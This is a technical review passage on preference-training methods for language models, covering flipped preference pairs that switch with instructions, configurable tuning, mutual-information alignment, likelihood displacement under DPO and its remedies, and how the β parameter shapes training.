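In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write over 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the ranking of two responses. They used these to test models that score or compare responses. In one example, the user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Under one context, the essay should give nutritional and historical facts, and under the other, it should discuss the effect on the food industry. Without the context, every model's accuracy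 was near chance, from 0.49 to 0.52. With the context, existing models scored between 0.68 and 0.93 on the version of the dataset with short criteria.

An older dataset, Preference Bench, also supplies a context with each example, but the better response is usually clear without it. The same models scored between 0.80 and 0.95 with the context removed, and restoring it added at most about 0.02. High accuracy on such data is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the context.

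Pitis and colleagues then replaced the context with an instruction to rate bad responses higher. Prometheus-2, a judge model trained on data like Preference Bench, still agreed with the ordinary ranking 71% of the time. When they fine-tuned a reward model on a mixture that included reversals, its agreement fell from 51% to 29%, so it had become much more responsive to the instruction. On ordinary chatbot conversations, however, the fine-tuned model still agreed 52% of the time.

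DPO-trained policies have a similar problem with images. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 preference pairs about images, then repeated the training with every image removed. The model trained without images scored about the same or slightly better on a test of factual accuracy about images. Training evidently made little use of the images, and the researchers warn that DPO may ignore parts of other inputs too.

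### Finding an instruction that a rejected response satisfies

CST's safe prompt had an obvious opposite, but many instructions don't, and a response that fails one instruction may not be a good answer to any other. In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) start from the failed response and write a prompt to fit it.

Their method, BPS, uses prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a request for a Chinese answer in exactly two bullet points. The model being trained, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, might give a good answer with three bullets. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then supplies a hint, and the Qwen model uses it to write a corrected answer. The correction beats the failure under the original prompt, which gives an ordinary forward pair. Gemini also writes a new prompt that the failed answer fully satisfies, and a separate check confirms that the failure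 beats the correction there. The result is a flipped pair. (Most of these constraints concern format and wording, so they are closer to task instructions than to a refusal policy, but the structure is the same.)

From 2,000 starting prompts, the process produced 1,443 forward pairs and 282 reverse pairs. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained with plain DPO and tested the rankings on 146 held-out flipped pairs:

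| Training data | Correct under original prompt | Correct under the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pairs only | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Plus 282 duplicated forward pairs | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Plus 282 mechanically reversed pairs | 95.9% | 32.9% |
| Plus 282 BPS reverse pairs | 100.0% | 62.3% |

With only forward pairs, training pushed the failed response down under almost every prompt, including those it satisfied. Duplicating forward pairs changed nothing, so BPS's gain didn't come from having more examples. The mechanical version follows an idea from *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), which reverses each constraint that a response failed, so that the response becomes correct. The original method also requires a larger reward margin when the two responses differ on more constraints. The mechanical version helped much less than a prompt written for the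 response. When the researchers shuffled the new prompts among the reverse pairs as another control, the model averaged 33.2 on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, below both BPS's 35.5 and the untrained model's 33.6.

The 62.3% figure is the share of pairs with a positive reward margin per token. This margin measures change from the untrained model given the same prompt. In the other 38% of pairs, training left the ranking no better than prompting alone, or made it worse. The average margin under the new prompts was only 0.011, and Wang, Lu and colleagues describe the result as a shift rather than a complete reversal of preference.

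One reason may be that most examples don't belong to flipped pairs. If every reverse pair has its forward partner in the data, 564 of the 1,725 examples do. By the log 2 argument, a model that ignored the prompts could then still reach an average loss of about 0.23. Adding more reverse pairs isn't a simple fix, because the IFBench average fell from 35.5 to 32.8 when the researchers raised the ratio of reverse to forward pairs from 0.195 to 0.30.

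Average answer length on IFBench rose from 1,584 tokens to 5,920 after forward-only training, but only to 2,565 with BPS. That fits the derivation, since a longer response that wins once and loses once provides little overall push towards length. A separate experiment tested switching more directly, using function calls, in which a model must supply the right arguments to a piece of software. The model produced the right call under both prompts in 48.9% of cases with BPS and 44.3% with forward pairs only. This modest gain came from a run with just 51 reverse pairs.

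### Requests on which the instructions agree

Gallego's method treats its two system prompts as exact opposites, so the probability that the safe response wins under one equals the probability that it loses under the other. That suits "harmless" and "uncensored", but many instructions overlap. The strict and permissive instructions call for different responses to the lock request, but both call for a helpful answer about boiling an egg and a refusal to help with a bomb. If the preferred response changed with the instruction in every training pair, the policy could learn to comply with everything under the permissive instruction.

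The training data therefore also needs pairs whose winner is the same under both instructions, and someone has to decide which pairs those are. BPS excludes failures with false, unsafe or incomplete content from the reverse set. Only 316 of 2,428 near misses reached the final check, and 282 of those passed. When three annotators judged each of 200 held-out examples, the majority agreed with the reverse ranking 99% of the time.

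Longer sets of principles make these decisions harder. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) argues that a constitution is "not yet an executable decision rule", because its results depend on the model that applies it. Different models can interpret the same principles differently when they label pairs. A labeling error on one side of a flipped pair is especially harmful, because the same response then wins under both instructions. At the start of training, the combined gradient of the two examples contains only the part they have in common, so they train the model to prefer that response in general instead of switching with the instruction.

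### From two settings to a scale

Flipped pairs can also teach different degrees of a behaviour. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) does this with detailed marking schemes called rubrics. One rubric rewards absurd, fragmented writing, with criteria such as an unstable narrator and invented words.

Configurable preference tuning (CPT) gives a strong teacher model a rubric, a writing task and a target score, and asks for a response that would earn the score. In a film review example, a high target produces a fragmented, illogical review, and a low target produces a conventional one. The teacher also summarises each combination of rubric and score as a system prompt of two or three sentences. Two responses with different target scores are then paired in two training examples, one with each response's system prompt, and the response that matches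 the prompt wins. A moderate response can beat a more extreme one under the moderate prompt, so the model can't learn that the more extreme response is always better.

Gallego first checked whether the teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, could hit their targets. When asked for a low score, they averaged 14.1 and 23.1 out of 100 according to a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge. When asked for an extremely high score, they averaged 96.3 and 97.9. The training set used four rubrics and three score levels, with 900 samples in total. Gallego trained five models on it for one pass and compared them with the same models given only the system prompts. Accuracy here is the share of responses whose score from the judge fell in the intended band:

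| Model | Accuracy, prompted only | Accuracy after CPT | Rank correlation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocinante-12B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.76, 0.88 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.90, 0.93 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.74, 0.93 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.85, 0.92 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.92, 0.93 |

CPT beat prompting on every model. However, untrained Phi-4 already had a rank correlation of 0.92, meaning that responses meant to score higher usually did. It was changing its style in the right direction but often missing the band. The top band started at 92.5, so much of CPT's improvement may have come from making models respond more strongly to the prompts.

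The evaluation also resembled the training setup, since it reused the training rubrics and system prompts. A language model scored each response against the same rubric. The results therefore show that the models learnt these particular styles. Gallego also didn't fine-tune a model on the teachers' preferred responses alone, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the flipped pairs and how much came from copying stronger models.

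### Contrasting instructions as well as responses

The pairs so far compare two responses under one instruction, but a method can also keep the response fixed and compare two conditions. To stop their model from ignoring images, Wang, Zhou and colleagues added examples with the same question and response but two images, the original and a badly cropped version. The loss favours a higher reward for the response with the original image than with the cropped one.

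mDPO uses the single-response shortcut that the DPO derivation rules out. The loss can still be a useful training signal, but its result no longer has the usual interpretation as a difference in reward. The shortcut seemed to help in practice, as the 3-billion-parameter model's score for factual accuracy about images rose from 2.28 out of 6 with DPO to 2.96 with mDPO. Part of that gain may come from another term that mDPO adds to keep the preferred response likely.

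*IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to text, using preferences over inputs as well as outputs. On complex instructions, the paper reports gains over DPO of 2.18% on data like the training set and 2.83% on other data.

Joint preference optimization (JPO) compares combinations of request and response. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) ask which response better answers its own request, even when the requests are unrelated. In one example, annotators had rejected a suggestion to bathe an itchy dog and a refusal to share a chili recipe, each in favour of another answer to the same request. When they compared the two rejected answers, they preferred the advice about the dog. When both answers had previously won or both had lost, annotators chose a winner 71% of the time.

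JPO's loss resembles DPO's, but replaces the probability of the response with the joint probability of the request and response:

loss = −log σ(β · log[πθ(x₁, y₁) / πref(x₁, y₁)] − β · log[πθ(x₂, y₂) / πref(x₂, y₂)])

Here y₁ is the winner. If the policy is treated as a generator of both requests and responses, every combination of request and response has the same normaliser, which cancels even when x₁ and x₂ differ. But the joint probability includes the probability of the request, so the loss also trains the model to write winning requests. If the inputs were alignment instructions, the loss could fall because the model had become more likely to write one instruction than the other, even though an operator would supply both. When the two inputs are identical, the request probabilities cancel and JPO becomes DPO.

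Bansal and colleagues found that JPO's win rate against reference answers was 5.2 percentage points higher than DPO's on summarisation and 3.3 points higher on dialogue. JPO had the extra comparisons between different requests in those tests, but it still led by 4.2 points on summarisation when the total number of comparisons was equal. These experiments tested general quality, with user requests as inputs, and the ranking of a pair of responses never depended on an alignment instruction.

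Self-supervised alignment with mutual information (SAMI) is closer to flipped pairs and needs no preference labels. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, begin with a language model that writes principles and their opposites. They combine these into short constitutions, and the model in training answers each request under two of them, c₁ and c₂. This gives two responses, y₁ and y₂. SAMI then computes the likelihood of each response under each constitution and averages four losses:

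contrast over responses: −log σ(log π(y₁ | c₁, x) − log π(y₂ | c₁, x)), and the mirror image under c₂

contrast over constitutions: −log σ(log π(y₁ | c₁, x) − log π(y₁ | c₂, x)), and the mirror image for y₂

With two constitutions, the contrast over responses is a flipped pair with β = 1 and no reference model. The contrast over constitutions compares how well each constitution predicts a given response. Together, the two contrasts are meant to increase mutual information, which measures how much knowing the constitution helps to predict the response. For the contrast over constitutions, log 2 minus the expected loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. A model that ignores the constitution has a loss of exactly log 2, so the bound is zero. The contrast over responses gives the same kind of bound only under the further assumption that the sampled responses are equally likely overall.

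Fränken and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a base model, in three rounds. GPT-4 judged that the trained model's answers followed the desired principles better than the untrained model's on 66% of queries from a helpfulness dataset and 77% from a harmlessness dataset. When asked how to pick a lock, the untrained model listed the tools and steps, while the trained model claimed that lock-picking is illegal in most jurisdictions and recommended a locksmith. Both models had a constitution that called for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the example shows that the trained model responded more strongly to one constitution, not that it could switch between two.

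A later experiment used a wider range of instructions. It trained Llama-3-70B on summarisation principles such as talking like a pirate, along with their opposites. The trained model beat the untrained one in 60% of comparisons on principles used in training and 63% on new principles.

SAMI's automatic labels are useful only if the model already responds to the constitution at least weakly. If it doesn't, the two responses are interchangeable and the labels are noise. The loss also has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so Fränken and colleagues limited the number of updates. The final Mistral-7B model was six gradient steps from its starting point, and they warn that longer training can produce gibberish.

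*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024) compared SAMI with DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, using responses from the stronger instruction-tuned version. GPT-4 judged how well the answers followed a given constitution. SAMI won 57.5% of comparisons with DPO. Against supervised fine-tuning, SAMI won 58.2% and DPO won 56.5%.

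## Does a wider gap mean the preferred response has become more likely?

No. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-likelihoods, so both can fall as long as the rejected one falls faster. Take the strict lock-picking pair again, with two invented policies and β at 0.1:

| | Refusal (preferred) | Explanation (rejected) | Corrected gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
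| Reference model | −40 | −46 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Policy A | −38 | −50 | 6 | 0.44 |
| Policy B | −44 | −60 | 10 | 0.31 |

Policy B has a lower loss than policy A, even though policy A makes the refusal about 7 times as likely as the reference model does and policy B makes it about 55 times less likely.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training lowers the loss but the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses ends below its starting value.

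Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the preferred response loses must go to other responses. Suppose that under the strict instruction a model can give only three answers: a polite refusal with probability 0.50, a curt refusal with 0.30 and an explanation with 0.20. The training pair ranks the polite refusal above the curt one. If training changes the probabilities to 0.30, 0.01 and 0.69, the model has learnt this ranking well, since the polite refusal is now 30 times as likely as the curt one, up from 1.7 times. But the total probability of refusing has dropped from 0.80 to 0.31.

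Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, such as rewordings of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The three-answer example shows catastrophic displacement, because an explanation that wasn't in the training pair has become the most likely answer.

### How pushing down one response drags down the other

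Let g+ and g− be the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-likelihoods. DPO moves the weights along g+ − g−. For a small step, the changes in log-likelihood are proportional to:

preferred response: |g+|² − g+·g−

rejected response: g+·g− − |g−|²

gap between them: |g+ − g−|²

The dot product g+·g− measures how much the two gradients overlap. The gap can't shrink, because its change is the square |g+ − g−|². But the preferred response becomes less likely if the overlap is greater than |g+|². With |g+|² = 1, |g−|² = 4 and an overlap of 1.5, the log-likelihood of the preferred response falls by 0.5 and that of the rejected response falls by 2.5, so the gap grows by 2.

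Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive the same condition for probabilities. They also claim that a step always improves the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, but this is true only of log-likelihoods. If the responses in the example start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, and the step changes their log-likelihoods by −0.05 and −0.25, the preferred response's probability falls by 0.024 and the rejected one's by only 0.002.

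A small step on one pair makes the preferred response less likely only if the rejected response has the larger gradient, because the overlap between the two gradients can't exceed |g+| × |g−|, so similarity alone isn't enough. One likely reason for a larger gradient is that the rejected response is longer, since every token contributes.

Gradients overlap when the model processes two responses in similar ways. An identical opening has no direct effect, because its likelihood is the same in both responses and cancels from the gap. After the responses diverge, the network's hidden embeddings (the vectors it computes from the text so far) can remain similar. A change to the weights that makes one continuation less likely then tends to make the other less likely too.

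Razin and colleagues turn this into a score for each training pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

CHES = H+·H− − |H+|²

H+ and H− are the sums of the hidden embeddings over each response. The score resembles the gradient condition, and a higher value predicts more displacement. To test this, the researchers trained a model on each of five 512-pair subsets of UltraFeedback, chosen at different levels of the score. The subsets' ranking by score exactly matched their ranking by how much probability the preferred responses lost, and on the low-scoring subsets the preferred responses became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, didn't predict the losses. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, which fits the point about gradient size.

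### Where the lost probability goes

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. Pushing down a rejected token lowers its logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains most. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) credits this "squeezing effect" to Ren and Sutherland. Razin and colleagues show that squeezing can't fully explain displacement. In the simple linear model that Ren and Sutherland analysed, the upward push on the preferred token always outweighs this effect, so displacement never occurs.

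To test where DPO moves probability, Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to 11 × 12 from a small Qwen model. They used five correct answers as preferred responses and five wrong ones as rejected responses, leaving out the model's single most likely answer. DPO made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, so this wasn't displacement. But it also made the omitted answer more likely, which shows that probability can move to a response outside the training pairs.

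Razin and colleagues found larger shifts with one-word answers. They trained each model for 100 steps on a single prompt, which asked whether it would say a given statement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised the probability of other tokens, including "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

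These figures, however, are the largest drops between any two steps of a run, not changes from start to finish. In the OLMo runs, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 variants of "no" had almost all the probability. Four of the six preferred tokens in the paper's main results ended more probable on average than they began, so those runs don't meet the paper's definition of displacement. The experiment is better evidence that probability can shift to an opposite answer partway through training, so it matters when training stops.

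### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The strongest evidence of harm comes from an experiment on safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and sampled two responses per request from each model, using about 370 requests for training. They marked refusals as preferred to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. Both responses were refusals for over 70% of the requests, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, as in the three-answer example.

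After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. The training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop.

The researchers chose the highest learning rate at which the loss still fell, which was 50 times the rate in their one-word tests. A lower rate might have done less damage. They also trained on pairs with one human-labelled refusal and one non-refusal, and found neither displacement nor a drop in refusals. Those runs used a fifth of that highest rate, so the different pairs may not account for all of the improvement.

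Displacement can also do harm in mathematics, because few responses are correct and the lost probability will usually go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier papers in which DPO tended to worsen performance on maths and reasoning.

### When a lower likelihood helps

Answers can also improve while the preferred response becomes less likely. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related losses, with six settings for each. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo.

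Models usually performed best when they gave the preferred responses a moderate likelihood, not when the likelihood was highest or the gap widest. Shi and colleagues call the decline beyond that point likelihood over-optimisation. A curve with one bend fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability with about a quarter less error than a straight line. A curve always fits at least as well as a line, but a quarter is a sizeable improvement. Models with lower likelihoods gave more varied answers, while those with higher likelihoods did better on factual questions.

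This comparison across training runs doesn't establish that lowering the likelihood caused the better answers, but it suggests that developers shouldn't treat every fall as a fault. Shi and colleagues propose two signs that the likelihood has fallen too far, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. One is a drop in the entropy of these tokens, which means that probability is concentrating on a few of them. In the DPO runs, entropy first rose and then fell, often peaking at the same time as win probability. The other is a decline in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes the output more random.

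### What this means for flipped pairs

Razin and colleagues' theory covers one-token responses that are preferred in one example and rejected in another, which they call "contradicting samples". In their formula for how the preferred token's likelihood changes, the token's own example contributes an increase of c·|h|², where c is a positive number and h is the prompt's hidden embedding. For a flipped pair at the start of training, the other example contributes a decrease of c·(h·h′), where h′ is the embedding under the other instruction.

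If the two instructions produce similar embeddings, these pushes nearly cancel. For example, with |h|² = 1 and h·h′ = 0.95, the partner removes 95% of the upward push. The remaining terms depend on the tokens and can be negative. Flipping therefore removes some of the protection against displacement, at least in this simplified model.

The result could be a policy that appears to switch perfectly when judged by its gaps:

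| | Strict instruction, refusal preferred | Permissive instruction, explanation preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model: preferred, rejected | −40, −46 | −45, −42 |
| Policy: preferred, rejected | −48, −62 | −50, −55 |
| Raw gap | 14 | 5 |
| Corrected gap | 8 | 8 |

Both raw gaps are positive, and the loss on each example has fallen to 0.37. But the refusal is about 3,000 times less likely under the strict instruction than before training, and the explanation is about 150 times less likely under the permissive one. If the lost probability went to paraphrases of the preferred responses, the model would still switch between refusing and explaining. If it went to the same vague answer under both instructions, the model would no longer switch, and the reward margins wouldn't show it.

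The risk probably depends on the kind of pair. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower CHES scores, after adjusting for length, than pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals. This suggests that the risk is lower in the lock example. Flipped pairs that differ only in tone or format are more likely to have similar embeddings. This may also be true of the BPS pairs, which match a failed answer with a corrected version.

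Length could also make the two sides of a flipped pair unequal. Under the strict instruction, the rejected explanation is usually longer than the preferred refusal, and longer rejected responses tend to coincide with high scores. The refusal may therefore be more prone to losing probability under the strict instruction than the explanation is under the permissive one.

The experiments on displacement by Razin, Shi, Jian and their colleagues didn't test switching between instructions, so the evidence for flipped pairs is indirect. Gallego's CST models matched their system prompts in nearly all sampled answers, which rules out a severe failure in that small test. The BPS ranking results are less informative, because a margin can be positive either because the preferred response became more likely or because the rejected response's likelihood fell further than the preferred one's. A direct test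 would track the log-likelihoods of both responses in each flipped pair under both instructions, and compare the answers the model samples under each instruction.

### Penalising a fall below the reference model

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the gap when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

loss = −log σ(β · [Δ − λ · max(0, log πref(y+ | I, x) − log πθ(y+ | I, x))])

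Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Under policy B, the refusal's log-likelihood was 4 below its reference value, so with λ = 5 the penalty is 20. This reduces the gap from 10 to −10 and raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31. Policy A has no shortfall and therefore no penalty, so its loss stays at 0.44, which is now lower than policy B's.

DPO-Positive's penalty discourages a fall in the preferred response's likelihood but does not always prevent it, although *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes it as doing so. While active, the penalty multiplies the upward push on the preferred response by 1 + λ, and a large enough overlap can still outweigh this. It also penalises benign displacement, such as probability moving from one good refusal to its paraphrases. The penalty is zero once the preferred response is back at its reference likelihood, so it gives no extra push to an explanation to which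 the reference model already assigned a very low likelihood.

### Adding a supervised loss

Another common remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred response, −λ · log π(y+ | I, x), to the DPO loss. Razin and colleagues prove that this adds λ · |g+|² to the change in the preferred response's log-likelihood, which always raises it. In the earlier gradient example, with β = 0.1 at the start of training, any λ above 0.025 would stop the log-likelihood from falling.

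In the refusal experiment, the supervised term prevented the drop in refusals. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also reports little decline in the likelihood of preferred responses with such a term, but it has no comparison run without the term, so displacement might not have occurred even without it. Shi and colleagues found that the term had little effect on performance when it barely changed the likelihood, and that larger changes could push the likelihood past the point where performance was best.

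Flipped pairs make λ harder to set. If the two instructions produce similar gradients, the two DPO updates mostly cancel, but the two supervised terms don't. They make both the refusal and the explanation more likely under either one, so they do little to make the model respond differently to the two instructions. The supervised terms can therefore dominate the update even when λ is modest. Wanaskar and colleagues report that a supervised term destroyed the margin in CITA, their own method of preference training with alignment instructions.

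Jian and colleagues build supervised training into a two-level method called stable preference optimization (SPO). At each step, an inner loop runs several updates of supervised training to estimate the lowest supervised loss the model could reach. The outer step then minimises the DPO loss plus a penalty for exceeding that estimate. A further penalty applies when the rejected response has a larger gradient than the preferred one, the condition under which a small step can lower the preferred response. (The paper presents this second penalty as a guard against increases in the rejected response, but that would require the opposite sign.)

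They tested SPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Model | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then SPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.3% | 44.3% | 35.4% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 5.1% | 50.5% | 49.6% | 54.4% |

DPO lowered accuracy on both models, while SPO raised it. But SPO also included more supervised training, so we can't tell from these results how much the two-level design contributed. The inner loop adds computation at every step, and the gradient penalty requires second derivatives, which are computationally demanding for large models.

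Two newer methods change the preference loss. Gate-DPO, from *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weakens the downward push on a rejected response that is already very unlikely. SquaredPO, from *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), replaces the KL divergence with a different measure of distance from the reference model. SquaredPO reduced displacement in the paper's experiments, but the paper proves only that its condition for resisting displacement is necessary, not sufficient.

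### Filtering out similar pairs

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, filtering the data raised refusal rates above their starting level by more than adding a supervised loss did. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, about 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell when they kept more. Computing the scores takes only one pass through the data, so the main drawback is the loss of the discarded examples. That may be acceptable for a single behaviour like refusal, but a model that must follow many instructions needs examples of each.

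Filtering also has to keep or remove both examples in a flipped pair together. The score depends on which response is preferred, so one example can pass the threshold while the other fails. If the filter removes only the failing example, the remaining one no longer teaches the model to switch its preference.

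## How does β control the sharpness of preference learning?

Every DPO loss multiplies the reference-corrected gap by β, but published accounts disagree about β's effect. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, write that a larger β sharpens the decision boundary and enforces stronger updates, while a smaller one ties the policy more tightly to the reference model. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) states the opposite, that a larger β strengthens the KL constraint and keeps the policy near its starting point.

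Each account describes a real effect. A larger β makes the sigmoid steeper, so the same gap gives a more confident ranking. At a gap of 10, the loss assigns the correct ranking a probability of 0.62 with β = 0.05 and 0.993 with β = 0.5. The steeper sigmoid also means that a smaller gap is enough for a low loss, so the policy can stop much closer to the reference model. Reaching a probability of 0.9 takes a gap of 44 with β = 0.05 but only 4.4 with β = 0.5.

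### The push on a single pair

The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap shows both effects:

∂loss / ∂Δ = −βσ(−βΔ)

Because of the minus sign, gradient descent widens the gap. The size of the gradient is the product of β and σ(−βΔ), which is the probability that the loss still assigns to the wrong ranking. He and colleagues call these factors scale and saturation, respectively.

| β | Push at a gap of −10 | Push at 0 | Push at 10 | Gap needed for a probability of 0.9 |
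|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0.014 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.497 | 0.250 | 0.003 | 4.4 |

At the start of training, the gap is zero and the push is β/2, so a larger β pushes harder. A larger β also pushes harder on a pair that training has made worse. But once the gap reaches 10, the push is greatest at a β of about 0.13 and is almost zero at β = 0.5.

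Updates from a pair shrink as the policy learns it, because the probability of the wrong ranking falls roughly as e^(−βΔ) once the pair is well separated. The update falls to half its starting value at a gap of Δ = 1.1/β, which is 22 for β = 0.05 and 2.2 for β = 0.5. Later updates therefore come mostly from pairs that the policy hasn't yet learnt.

Sharpness in the strict sense is the curvature of the loss, or how fast the push changes as the gap grows:

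∂²loss / ∂Δ² = β²P(1 − P), with P = σ(βΔ)

The curvature of the loss is highest at a gap of zero, where it equals β²/4, so raising β from 0.05 to 0.5 multiplies the peak by 100. The larger β is, the more abruptly the gradient drops from strong to almost zero as the gap grows.

So the claim by He and colleagues about small values holds early in training, when the push is weak, but not for its eventual result. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* that a lower β can separate the responses in some pairs more clearly, despite the softer boundary, and in others less clearly.

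### β as KL weight divided by label noise

The derivation of DPO used β for the weight on the KL penalty. That is correct only if the noise in the annotators' choices has a standard size. Kruzhilov separates the two quantities. Let λ be the KL weight and s the scale of the noise. The Bradley–Terry model becomes:

P(y+ beats y−) = σ((r(I, x, y+) − r(I, x, y−)) / s)

With a reward difference of 1, annotators choose the better response 88% of the time if s = 0.5, 73% if s = 1 and 62% if s = 2. The RLHF-optimal policy turns the reward difference into λΔ, as before, so the probability is σ(λΔ / s). Comparing this with DPO's σ(βΔ) gives:

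β = λ / s

We can infer only this ratio from preference data. For example, a KL weight of 0.1 with s = 1 gives the same loss as a KL weight of 0.2 with s = 2.

The formula also explains why β is described in two ways. A heavier KL penalty raises β and shrinks the optimal gap, which is the reward difference divided by λ. Less noisy annotators also raise β, but their choices are more one-sided, so the optimal gap stays the same. Raising β on an existing dataset doesn't change the annotators' choices, so the optimal gap shrinks as it would under a heavier KL penalty. For example, if annotators choose the preferred response 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 10 when β = 0.1 and 2 when β = 0.5.

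However, most datasets record only one choice per pair, so the loss has no minimum. Training stops when the gradient becomes too small to matter or the steps run out, and β affects how far the model has moved in either case.

### When a smaller β moved the policy less

If β acted only as a KL weight, lowering it should let the policy move further from the reference model. Kruzhilov tested this in a single-author preprint from August 2026. The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on about 36,000 pairs from the HelpSteer3 preference dataset. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. Each β setting had the same learning rate and five runs with different random seeds.

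The KL divergence per token rose from 0.04 at β = 0.0005 to 0.35 at 0.001 and 0.83 at 0.002, then fell to 0.54 at 0.01. The first gradients of these runs were proportional to β to within about 2%, as the formula for the push predicts.

In a denser sweep of 14 β values, with one to five runs each, the peak was at a slightly higher β, between 0.0025 and 0.003. The table shows some of the results on held-out pairs. The last column is the reward margin, which is the mean gap multiplied by β.

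| β | KL per token | Mean corrected gap | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0.03 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 3.7 |

The reward margin rises steadily down the table, while the gap and the KL divergence rise and then fall. The run with β = 0.3 has the largest reward margin even though its policy barely moved from the reference model, so someone who compared only the reward margins in the training logs would wrongly conclude that it had learnt the most.

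Kruzhilov explains the peak with a stopping tolerance, τ. In this model, training on a pair effectively ends when the push falls below τ, because of random variation between batches, a declining learning rate or a limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives the gap at which training stops:

Δ_stop = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1), for β greater than 2τ

If β is at most 2τ, the initial push of β/2 is already at or below the tolerance, so the model predicts no movement. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, the stopping gap rises quickly, peaks at a β of about 4.6τ, and then declines as the push on each pair falls to the tolerance at ever smaller gaps. On HelpSteer3, the position of the peak implies a τ of about 0.0006, so the dead zone ends at a β of about 0.0012.

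The curve matches the general shape of the sweep, but the test is weak. Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same runs the curve is meant to explain, and calls the agreement a consistency check. The predicted gaps are also about three times the measured averages, so the fit needs a free scaling factor. And the policy did move inside the dead zone, with a KL divergence of 0.35 per token at β = 0.001.

A simpler calculation from Kruzhilov's logged gradients explains the results at the smallest values of β. If the push had stayed at β/2 throughout the run and the gap had remained as sensitive to the weights as it was at the start, the mean gap would have reached about 14 at β = 0.0005 and 28 at β = 0.001. The measured gaps were 16 and 28. Those runs look slow rather than stuck, and more steps or a higher learning rate would probably have widened their gaps further. The best β in this sweep therefore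 depends on the training budget. In Kruzhilov's model, too, a higher learning rate lowers τ and moves the peak to a smaller β.

### Why loss values can't be compared across β

The DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the gap. A gap of 100 with β = 0.01 and a gap of 50 with β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, even though training has made the first gap twice as wide.

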